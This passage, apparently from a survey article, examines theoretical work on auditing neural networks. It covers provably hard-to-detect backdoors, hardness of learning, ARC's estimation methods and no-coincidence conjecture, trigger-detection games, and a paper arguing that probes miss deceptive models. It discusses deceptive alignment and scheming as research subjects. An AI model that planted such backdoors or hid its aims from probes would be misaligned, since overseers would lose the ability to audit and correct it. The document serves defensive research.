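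But the new backdoor fails the strict definition of undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues used, because √(m/n) is not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test with an advantage of about that size, in which the auditor adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The total averages mn in an honest network and about mn − m in a planted one. In the million-pixel example, these averages differ by about 1,000 out of a billion, while random variation typically moves the total by about 45,000. An auditor would need tens of thousands of networks from the same trainer to detect the difference reliably.

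A trainer could also use the same asymmetry honestly, to prove that it trained a network. It would publish the network and later reveal a collision, which nobody else could have found. Checking the proof takes only two queries. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without revealing the secret, would let the trainer reuse the collision.

### How big the network has to be

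The guarantees depend strongly on how much the first layer compresses its input. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the distortion of the later layers.

| Inputs (n) | First-layer outputs (m) | Distance, √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Divided by √(nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 8.4 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁹⁶ |

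Depth weakens the guarantee further. With the usual leaky relu factor of 0.01, each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100. Ten layers would reduce the figure in the second row from about 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, even if the later weight matrices preserved distances perfectly.

The first row gives the size that Bogdanov and colleagues used in a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the constraints did not stop the network from learning something useful.

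They then planted a backdoor and used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot. A good model should ignore an invisible change of one grey level per pixel, so they made the change larger. The altered picture's embedding was still much closer to the original's than another boot's embedding was.

The demonstration shows that the key works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. Under a bound of 0.57 on the advantage, an auditor could still identify a network's source up to 78% of the time. Even the simple sum of squares should be right about 58% of the time for one network, and about 98% of the time for a batch of 100 from the same trainer. The guaranteed strength is below 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the key gives its holder any advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for particular sizes to future work.

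They also tested how hard the search is in practice, using single-layer networks with 100 inputs. Three simple algorithms searched for a vector with entries −1, 0 or 1 that each planted matrix sends close to zero. One algorithm picks the single input with the smallest weights. The other two come from the 2025 paper with Vaikuntanathan, and the table gives the best of 100 runs for each.

| Outputs (m) | Planted vector | Smallest single input | Second algorithm | Third algorithm |
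|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the planted vector is nearly 200 million times better than anything the algorithms found. But these backdoors are much stronger than those the theorem covers, as Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge. The best vector in an honest matrix with 10 outputs should score around 3 × 10⁻⁵, by the counting argument above extended to vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. Fewer than one in 10⁵⁰ honest matrices would contain a vector as good as the planted one, so an auditor with unlimited time could recognise the planted matrices almost perfectly.

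Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient auditor could do so, but they have no proof. As evidence, they report that a standard statistical test found nothing unusual in any row of a planted matrix. That test only checks whether the numbers look Gaussian, so passing it is weak evidence about what a purpose-built detector could do.

The LLL algorithm for finding short lattice vectors is a more serious threat. If the planted vector is too extreme, it stands out enough that LLL is certain to find it. In experiments with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the planted vector was not too extreme. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail in larger cases, but an auditor could avoid those errors by using more precise arithmetic. They report no tests of lattice algorithms stronger than LLL. One hundred dimensions is also well below the several hundred at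 which Regev guessed that finding shortest vectors becomes extremely difficult. The table is therefore poor evidence that a determined auditor would fail at this size.

### Reconstructing a network from examples

An auditor without access to the weights might try to build a copy of the model from a record of its past inputs and outputs, and study the copy. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, proved that building the copy can be hard even when the original is small and has random weights.

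Daniely and Vardi studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights. The output is the sum of the hidden units, cut off at 0 and 1. With n inputs, the proof needs only about (log n)² hidden units. The learner sees inputs drawn from some distribution, along with the network's outputs, and must produce a predictor with average squared error at most 1/10. It only has to succeed with probability 3/4 over the choice of weights and its own random choices. They proved that no efficient learner can do this for every distribution of inputs, whether the weights are Gaussian, uniform over an interval, or randomly +1 or −1.

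Daniely and Vardi's theorem applies to networks with random weights, whereas earlier hardness results let an adversary choose the weights. If a property holds for at least 90% of these random networks, assuming it is not enough to make networks efficiently learnable for every distribution of inputs. This rules out a broad version of the hope, shared by many researchers, that real networks are easier to learn because their weights have some helpful property that random weights also have. A property that does make networks learnable in this sense would have to be absent from more than 10% of the random networks, though trained networks might still have it.

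The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random K-SAT formulas from satisfiable ones, and does not use lattices. K-SAT formulas are like 3SAT formulas but have K literals in each clause. More clauses make the problem easier, and the best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about n to the power K/2 clauses, where n is the number of variables. Daniely and Vardi assume that for any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰, the problem is hard with that many clauses if K is large enough. Like the hardness of planted clique, this assumption is not known to follow from the hardness of any worst-case problem.

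The claim that most networks are hard to learn also needs a qualification, because the theorem is average-case only in the weights. The weights are drawn at random, and an adversary who knows them then chooses the distribution of inputs. A learner that fails on those inputs might do well on ordinary ones, so the theorem doesn't show that a record of a model's everyday use would not be enough to copy the model.

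Daniely and Vardi's result also doesn't apply to an auditor who holds the weights. That auditor already has an exact copy of the network, so they don't need to learn it, only to understand what it does. Even a black-box auditor has an advantage over Daniely and Vardi's learner, because the auditor can choose queries, while the learner must use the examples it is given.

### Estimating the average output

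Some questions about random networks can be answered quickly. For example, an auditor can estimate a network's average output over random inputs by running it on many such inputs and averaging the results. This is efficient for any network whose outputs don't vary too widely, whether or not its weights are random. To reduce the typical error to ε times the outputs' standard deviation, the auditor needs about 1/ε² inputs.

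The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that studies how to predict the behaviour of neural networks from their weights, has developed a faster method for random networks. A small example shows how it can avoid running the network at all. Take two Gaussian inputs x₁ and x₂, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and a network that computes

relu(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2·relu(x₁)

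The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is Gaussian with standard deviation 5. The relu of a Gaussian variable with mean 0 averages about 0.40 times the variable's standard deviation. The two hidden units therefore average about 2.0 and 0.40, and the network's output averages about 2.0 − 2 × 0.40 = 1.2.

With a second hidden layer, the calculation is no longer exact. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so they aren't Gaussian, and they are correlated because both depend on x₁. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks these complications with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for Gaussian variables, so they measure how a set of variables differs from Gaussian ones.

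The auditor starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes those of each layer in turn. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to an exact formula. For ReLU, the method uses a polynomial approximation, chosen to fit best where the unit's input is most likely to fall. After the last layer, the first-order cumulant is the estimate of the average output.

This method suits wide networks because each unit adds up many small contributions, and such sums tend to be nearly Gaussian. The auditor can then ignore cumulants above some order K. With n units in each layer, the average squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. For 256 units and K = 3, the method is about as accurate as taking 17 million samples, ignoring constants.

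Two different units in a random network usually have a small covariance, of about 1/√n, so the calculation can drop its higher powers with little loss of accuracy. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. ARC's researchers therefore handle terms with repeated units separately. When they left out both this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

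### What the proof guarantees

In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* reported an experiment and a sketch of a proof that cumulant propagation could match sampling. The full proof appeared in May 2026 in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, which considers fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers. Sampling takes about n²/ε² steps, with about n² for each run of the network. A basic version of cumulant propagation matches this, and a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes about n/ε².

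For a network with 10,000 units per layer and a target error of 0.0001, sampling takes about 10¹⁶ steps and the faster method about 10¹², ignoring constants. The faster bound holds only when ε is no larger than about 1/n. The proof also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it.

The method has an average-case guarantee over random weights, so it does not protect an auditor from a trainer who picks unusual ones. The speed-up requires white-box access because the method reads the weights, whereas sampling needs only queries.

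In experiments on relu networks with 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues measured accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations. The best versions of the methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work, notes that the methods nevertheless often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

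### Rare outputs

Sampling is much weaker for rare events, which an auditor may care about more than the average. If a failure happens once in a million inputs, 5,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. ARC gives an example of how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. An auditor would need to sample about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe, but one who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them.

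Random networks have no such structure, but cumulant propagation still helps. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a certain value inside a random network exceeds 3. Sampling with a similar amount of computation, which came to 5,695 samples, did worse than guessing zero for events with a probability below about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for events 100 times rarer, at about 1 in 570,000.

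This does not help an auditor find the collisions described earlier. Each input in a colliding pair can have an ordinary output, so even a complete list of how often each output occurs would not reveal the pair. Estimating how often two random inputs collide would not help either, because the closest collisions are exponentially rare. The theorem covers only errors no smaller than some fixed inverse power of n, so an estimate of zero would always be accurate enough. The average output reflects typical inputs, not the few exceptional ones that determine the closest collision.

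### Deep, recurrent and trained networks

More layers make the estimates worse, because each layer's approximation errors carry over to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L hidden layers. Going from 4 layers to 32 would multiply this bound by 8ᴷ, or 512 when K = 3. In their experiments with 8 hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. They do not know whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows, or as the required error shrinks for narrow networks.

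ARC has since launched a public contest for better methods, with more than $150,000 in prizes, acknowledging that its own methods fail as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, announced in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* that the warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 units and that the next round uses 32 layers. Contestants may also use sampling, so the results should give some indication of whether reading the weights still helps at 32 layers.

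Other architectures may be harder even with random weights. ARC expects recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder. Repetition can create complicated structure by chance, and recurrent networks can in principle perform any computation.

Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the method ignores those. ARC has proposals for tracking them but no general solution. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated error. It learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply to random networks, and the small network was no longer random once training began.

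## Why might trained networks be easier to audit than theory allows?

Training moves a network's weights away from their random starting values, so the guarantees for random networks no longer apply. A trained network is not usually an adversary's work either. Researchers have suggested several reasons it might be easier to audit than the networks in the hardness theorems: training favours simple functions, efficient learning algorithms can also serve as defences, surprising behaviour usually has a reason, and a training run leaves a record of how the network developed. Each idea has some mathematical support, but the proofs cover much less than an auditor would want.

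### Simple functions with rare exceptions

Random weights can make a simple function far more likely than it would be if functions were picked uniformly at random. For example, a single unit might read seven yes-or-no inputs and output 1 if their weighted sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative one time in 128, and the unit then outputs 0 on every input. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, so a function picked uniformly at random would be this constant one with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

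Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2019 that deep networks have the same bias. They used a general bound on how often a random input to a fixed map produces a given output, which falls exponentially with the length of the output's shortest description. They applied this bound to the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. When they drew random weights for small networks, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

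Random weights are only the start of training. In 2025, Chris Mingard, Louis and two colleagues studied how gradient descent affects the bias toward simple functions. They accurately predicted which functions trained networks would learn on small yes-or-no tasks, using only the bias of random weights and how well each function fits the data. This is good evidence that, at least on small tasks, training tends to find a simple function among those that fit.

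Simplicity bias is much weaker evidence about rare inputs. Reversing a simple function's answer on a single 1,000-bit input adds about 1,000 bits to the function's description, to specify the input. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the new function is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than the original. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such functions, one for each input, so together they are as likely as the original, up to a constant factor. The training data hardly helps to choose between them, because nearly all of them agree with the original on every training example. Simplicity bias therefore makes any particular exception very unlikely without making it unlikely that there is an exception somewhere. An exception with a short description, such as a certain date, also takes far fewer than 1,000 extra bits, so the bias against it is weaker.

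Many of the small transformers that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained to check sums passed every ordinary test but still made a few errors on other inputs.

An auditor might hope that a rare exception would at least look strange from the inside, because some part of the network would do something it almost never does. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a counterexample that Thomas Read found. With four variables, it compares the formula x₃x₄, where writing two variables together means "and", with this one:

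((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

The second formula simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, so the two disagree only when the first three variables are true and x₄ is false. The pattern extends to any number of variables, and with 100 of them the formulas disagree on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. Yet every gate in the long formula receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Some gates only combine the last variable with one other, so they receive each combination a quarter of the time. The rest form a chain. When the last variable is true, which is half the time, the chain copies one variable after another, and its gates already receive the combinations that they receive on the rare input. An auditor who watched each gate separately would see nothing unusual, even on the rare input.

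This formula was constructed deliberately, and there is no evidence that training produces anything like it. It shows only that ordinary-looking parts do not guarantee ordinary behaviour. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an auditor could simplify such a formula first, since the simplified version contains a term that is almost never true.

### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

Simplicity is more useful if the auditor has to judge one particular input. Christiano and colleagues study this question, which differs from asking whether a bad input exists, finding one, or detecting tampering. Their defender is an auditor who works while the model is in use and must decide whether the current input triggers a backdoor. They define success through a game:

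1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and must say which case it is.

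The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could pick an f that already had an exception at the trigger and create f* by moving the exception elsewhere. f and f* would then look the same to the defender, who could only guess.

The defender's confidence is the probability of winning. For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible confidence is

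max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender labels random inputs with the function it received, uses those labels to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual answer. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Since f* agrees with f almost everywhere, most samples contain no inputs where the two differ, and the prediction is usually the answer f would have given.

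Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each sample in the proof then contains about 200,000 inputs. At most a fifth of the samples contain an input on which f and f* disagree, and a prediction from a sample without such an input is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With a few thousand votes, the defender raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time, so its confidence is about 98.5%.

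If ε is one in a thousand instead, this guarantee no longer holds. The attacker can take roughly 1,000 equally likely inputs that functions in F can label in any combination, and flip the answer on one. The flipped function is as natural a member of F as the original, so the defender has no basis for telling the two apart.

Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game. The VC dimension of ReLU networks is usually at least about the number of weights, so for a network with a billion weights, ε would have to be well below one in a billion. A backdoor that needs a secret 100-bit key easily meets this condition.

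An appendix replaces the VC dimension with a measure of simplicity. The defender starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions, which could be weighted towards simple ones. It then samples a function that is likely under the prior and close to the one it received, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. If f has probability 2⁻ᴷ under the prior, the inequalities in the appendix imply that this test fails with probability at most about 0.7K/m × e^(2mε), where m sets how close the sampled function has to be. With K = 1,000, ε of one in a billion and m of a million, the bound is about 0.07%, however large the VC dimension.

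Christiano and colleagues also consider the case in which f is drawn from a fixed distribution rather than chosen by an attacker. That distribution could be the honest distribution of trained models, and the defender would then need to be accurate only on average. This case is the best support for the idea that simplicity protects against rare inputs. But the trigger must still be random, and sampling from the prior could take exponential time.

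### When an efficient defence exists

The defender in the VC bound also takes exponential time, but some classes can be defended efficiently. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, find a predictor that is nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below some inverse power of the input length. The defender uses the learning algorithm to make its predictions.

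Applying this to trained networks would require showing that they form an efficiently learnable class. Their having come from a learning algorithm doesn't prove this, because training found a network that fits the data it was given, while the defender needs an algorithm that can learn whatever function that network computes. Daniely and Vardi's result shows that, under their assumption, even some small random networks are hard to learn for badly chosen inputs. However, engineers routinely train one model to imitate another, and the defender needs the imitation to be accurate only on typical inputs.

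Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single input bits until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf that comes after k questions. For trees of limited size, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that flags any input whose leaf is too deep and takes no longer than running the tree once.

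Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the attacker may change the output on at most one input in a trillion, and the defender flags inputs that reach a depth of 20 or more. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree at most 1,000/2²⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reached a depth below 20 in both trees, the two leaves would fix at most 38 bits, and the trees would disagree on every input that shares those bits, which is at least one in 275 billion. That exceeds the attacker's limit, so the trigger must reach a depth of 20 or more in at least one tree. Because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker chooses the original tree, it almost always reaches that depth in the backdoored one.

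Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses information about how the function computes its answer, as this one does. No comparable defence is known for neural networks.

Efficient defence is impossible for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated circuit that computes a pseudorandom function with a secret key. After receiving the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works on every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer for the trigger. The backdoored circuit uses the punctured key and stores the wrong answer for the trigger.

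The proof that the defender fails uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key but stores the right answer. It computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation hides the difference. Anyone who could distinguish the third circuit from the backdoored one could work out the right answer from the punctured key, which is supposed to be infeasible. The backdoored circuit differs from the original on exactly one input, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game.

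Polynomial-size neural networks can simulate polynomial-size circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, these circuits are not efficiently learnable.

The researchers want to understand deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to misbehave otherwise. They acknowledge that their game differs from this case because its trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger results from its architecture and training data. A defender that relies on learning might also pick up the same deception. The researchers have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the model that recognises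 training.

### Does surprising behaviour always have a reason?

A mechanistic defence needs the network to have structure that an auditor can use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, expects such structure wherever behaviour would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who would expect there to be a reason if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, rather than the expected 10%. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a formal conjecture.

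The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit C has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

To see how unlikely this is, treat a random reversible circuit as a random shuffling of all the strings of 3n bits. Exactly 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros. Each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number that do is 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ. Treating the inputs as independent, and using the fact that (1 − q)ᴺ is about e^(−qN) when q is small, the probability that none of them does is

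(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. The post suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. For n = 20, there are at most about 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have property P by chance.

Yet some circuits do have it. One example reverses every bit, so an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. This circuit has an obvious reason for having the property, and ARC conjectures that every other circuit with the property has a reason too. In formal terms, there is an efficient verifier V that receives a circuit and an advice string, such that:

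- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some advice string of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice string at all.

The advice serves as the reason, but it need not be a proof, because V may also accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. For any given first n bits, only 2ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, so the expected number of bad outputs among them is about 1. The post estimates that the whole circuit has the property with probability roughly 1/e.

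The last estimate, a probability of about 1/e, assumes that the scrambling ignores the first n bits, as the post intends, so that every setting of those bits gives the same result. If each of the 2ⁿ settings scrambled the rest differently, the expected number of bad outputs across all of them would still be 2ⁿ. V must accept every circuit of the intended kind that has the property, and it may have no way to tell these circuits from those that lack it.

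### Why 99% is so different from 100%

If V never accepted a circuit that lacks property P, every circuit with the property would have a short proof that it does. Because checking the property is coNP-hard, NP would then equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. A footnote in the post sketches this argument but gets one word wrong.

For any Boolean circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit C′ whose input has three n-bit parts, x, y and z. C′ leaves x and y unchanged. It also leaves z unchanged if C(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is reversible.

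An input to C′ ends in n zeros exactly when z is all zeros. For such an input, the output also ends in n zeros if C(x) = 1, so property P fails. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. C′ therefore has P exactly when C(x) = 0 for every x, which means C is unsatisfiable. The footnote has "satisfiable" here, but "unsatisfiable" is correct, and it is also what coNP-hardness requires.

This argument no longer leads to NP = coNP when the conjecture requires V to reject only 99% of random circuits. C′ leaves two thirds of its bits unchanged, which a random circuit almost never does, so V can accept every circuit that does this, whether or not it has the property, and still meet the requirement. The hard worst-case formulas are then among the exceptions that the conjecture allows.

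In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers say they also believe that NP and coNP are different. They point out that V could first count the types of gate in a circuit and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as "possibly structured". Jacob Hilton of ARC adds that it matters little whether the 99% refers to all random circuits or only to those without the property, because almost no random circuits should have it.

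### Objections to the conjecture

ARC has proved a no-coincidence principle only in simpler settings. One concerns triangles in random graphs with three groups of n points. If n is 10,000 and each possible connection between groups is present with probability 1%, there are about a million triangles on average. For large enough n, any graph with far more triangles than average has a short advice string that an algorithm can check in linear time, while random graphs almost never have one. ARC's researchers decided this setting was too simple to be a good test and moved on to circuits.

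One critic in the discussion argued that the general principle must be false, because some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that V does not have to treat the advice as a proof. The critic replied that any system of heuristic arguments will also miss some cases, and that most mathematical facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them.

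The best reply is to estimate how many coincidences chance alone would produce. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so something with a 1% chance of happening in each should happen about ten times for no reason. A program that stops after exactly 100 steps may be a coincidence of this kind. Property P, however, is so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance, even if we search through all of them. This answers the objection about arbitrary facts, but does not show that every reason fits into a string of polynomial length.

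When asked why a circuit drawn at random from those with property P should have a short explanation, Eric Neyman of ARC said that in experiments with small circuits, the structure responsible for P was obvious. That is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for obscure structure, and he gave no results for large ones.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how close the conjecture comes to NP = coNP. Its argument converts each circuit that V wrongly accepts into another circuit and tests that one too, so each round filters out more mistakes. Under an extra assumption about these conversions, the 99% can be raised as close as desired to the share of circuits that lack the property. The argument does not reach NP = coNP because the verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the error shrinks. The post leans towards the view that the conjecture is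 false, but Hilton found even the stronger version plausible.

Disproving the conjecture would be very hard. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true, so a disproof would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

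Even if the conjecture is true, it promises only that advice exists. An auditor also has to find it.

### An explainer that watches training

ARC proposes to find the advice by building it up during training. The proposal rests on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle, which says that an algorithm with a suitable explanation of a network's structure should be able to estimate the network's average output without relying on samples, at least as well as sampling would in the same time.

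ARC calls such an algorithm mechanistic, and gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the network's average output as 1. If the known structure suggests an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator adds only the 100 observed outputs to that estimate and returns 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits. It would return 1 only if it had an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

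An explanation could succeed trivially by stating the average, so ARC requires it to help answer many questions about the network, drawn at random after the explanation is fixed. The explanation's length can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the network's description.

The "train and explain" version adds the training run. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G, and for every training algorithm T there should be an explaining algorithm E. E receives the same random seed as T, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, and takes at most a constant factor longer. G then receives the weights, the explanation, a question c and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its errors must satisfy

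average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the outputs

where both averages are over random questions and random training seeds.

This statement is about the honest distribution, since the seeds determine which networks T produces. It allows G to fail badly on a few unlucky training runs, as an average-case guarantee should. The basic version of the principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can search for the worst possible weights.

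T can be any training algorithm, even one that plants a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues similarly observe that a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger in their obfuscated circuits. But the auditor needs a true record of training. As with the random Fourier feature backdoor, revealing the random numbers is not enough if nobody can check that they were random.

An outside auditor would also have to trust the explanation. Suppose T tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can observe this and report it, but there may be no short proof for anyone who did not observe it. ARC accepts this because it wants accuracy on average over training runs. A version with checkable explanations would multiply the time G is allowed by the number of parameters.

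The principle also doesn't guarantee that an auditor will detect rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a billion and the auditor's budget allows a million samples. The variance is about 10⁻⁹, so the permitted squared error is about 10⁻¹⁵. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, well within that limit. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit, but the principle itself doesn't imply this.

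ARC has results for a few special cases:

| Problem | What training changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of many random planes | Nothing | ARC reports an algorithm that competes with sampling in theory and in tests |
| Average output of a wide random network | Nothing | Proved in 2026 for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions |
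| Average output of a network with one very wide hidden layer | The output weights | Partial progress, reported in 2025 |
| Any architecture and any training algorithm | Everything | Conjecture |

The third case is the closest to an audit of a trained model. The first layer stays random while gradient descent fits the output weights, as in the random-feature networks of the backdoor theorems. Cumulant propagation may fail on trained weights, so ARC's method approximates the network by a polynomial and stores the coefficients in the explanation. ARC believes this explanation can be learned alongside the output weights. The average output then depends on an infinite sum of terms built from the coefficients. In 2025, ARC could compute this sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

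A former ARC researcher raised a broader objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", and a model has to learn this as a brute fact about its data. But if an explanation may list brute facts, it might also list "the model behaves well when asked to", and a deceptive model would pass. The researcher adds that a preference for simplicity does not solve this problem, since it need not rule out scheming, in which a model hides aims that its trainers would reject.

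In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that its plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and to accept brute facts only about the network's training data. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data, while "the model behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts should exclude it. This position is clearer but more ambitious. The researcher conceded that a very specific question may need extra advice of its own, about as long as the question. A question about one secret trigger could be that specific.

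### Does training seek out hard cases?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that training makes models harder to audit. Probes are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception. Haralambiev argues that they detect a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. Training that rewards coherent answers would remove this conflict, and training a model to justify its behaviour in writing would make its decisions more complex. In this view, the worst case is an "attractor" that training pulls models towards as they become more capable.

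The theoretical part assumes that a model misbehaves on a set of inputs chosen by a pseudorandom function with a secret key. No efficient algorithm with only query access can then predict whether the model will misbehave on a new input. This result is correct and, as Haralambiev points out, average-case. But the set contains about half of all inputs, so anyone who could recognise the bad behaviour would see it within a few queries.

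The step from queries to probes is less convincing. Haralambiev argues that an efficient algorithm can compute the activations from the input, so a probe is also an efficient algorithm and must fail too. But computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The model must compute whether the input belongs to the set before it can respond accordingly. If one of its activations holds the result, a probe that reads that activation is right every time. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the paper treats the model as a black box and that extending the result to an auditor who reads the weights would require obfuscation, and offers that extension as a conjecture.

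The experimental evidence is also limited. Haralambiev trained small language models to be hostile on one topic, and probes usually caught those that only gave hostile replies but often missed those that first wrote a justification. The training deliberately aimed for this difference, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce it. In one of the main tests, the probe also flagged the unmodified model on 33% of checks in the layers that the paper emphasises, and on 83% in earlier layers, so it may have missed hostile models because it was a poor probe. The paper lists the complexity of the models' triggers as an open question, and without an answer there is no evidence that the triggers approach cryptographic hardness.

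The theorem even gives a reason to doubt the attractor claim, because it implies that gradient descent, like any efficient learning algorithm, cannot learn a given pseudorandom trigger from examples. Training could produce such a trigger only in some other way, such as by forming a new pseudorandom function, and the paper identifies nothing that would specifically reward this.

Trained networks may still be hard to read. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that training produces networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense, which the theorems do not cover.

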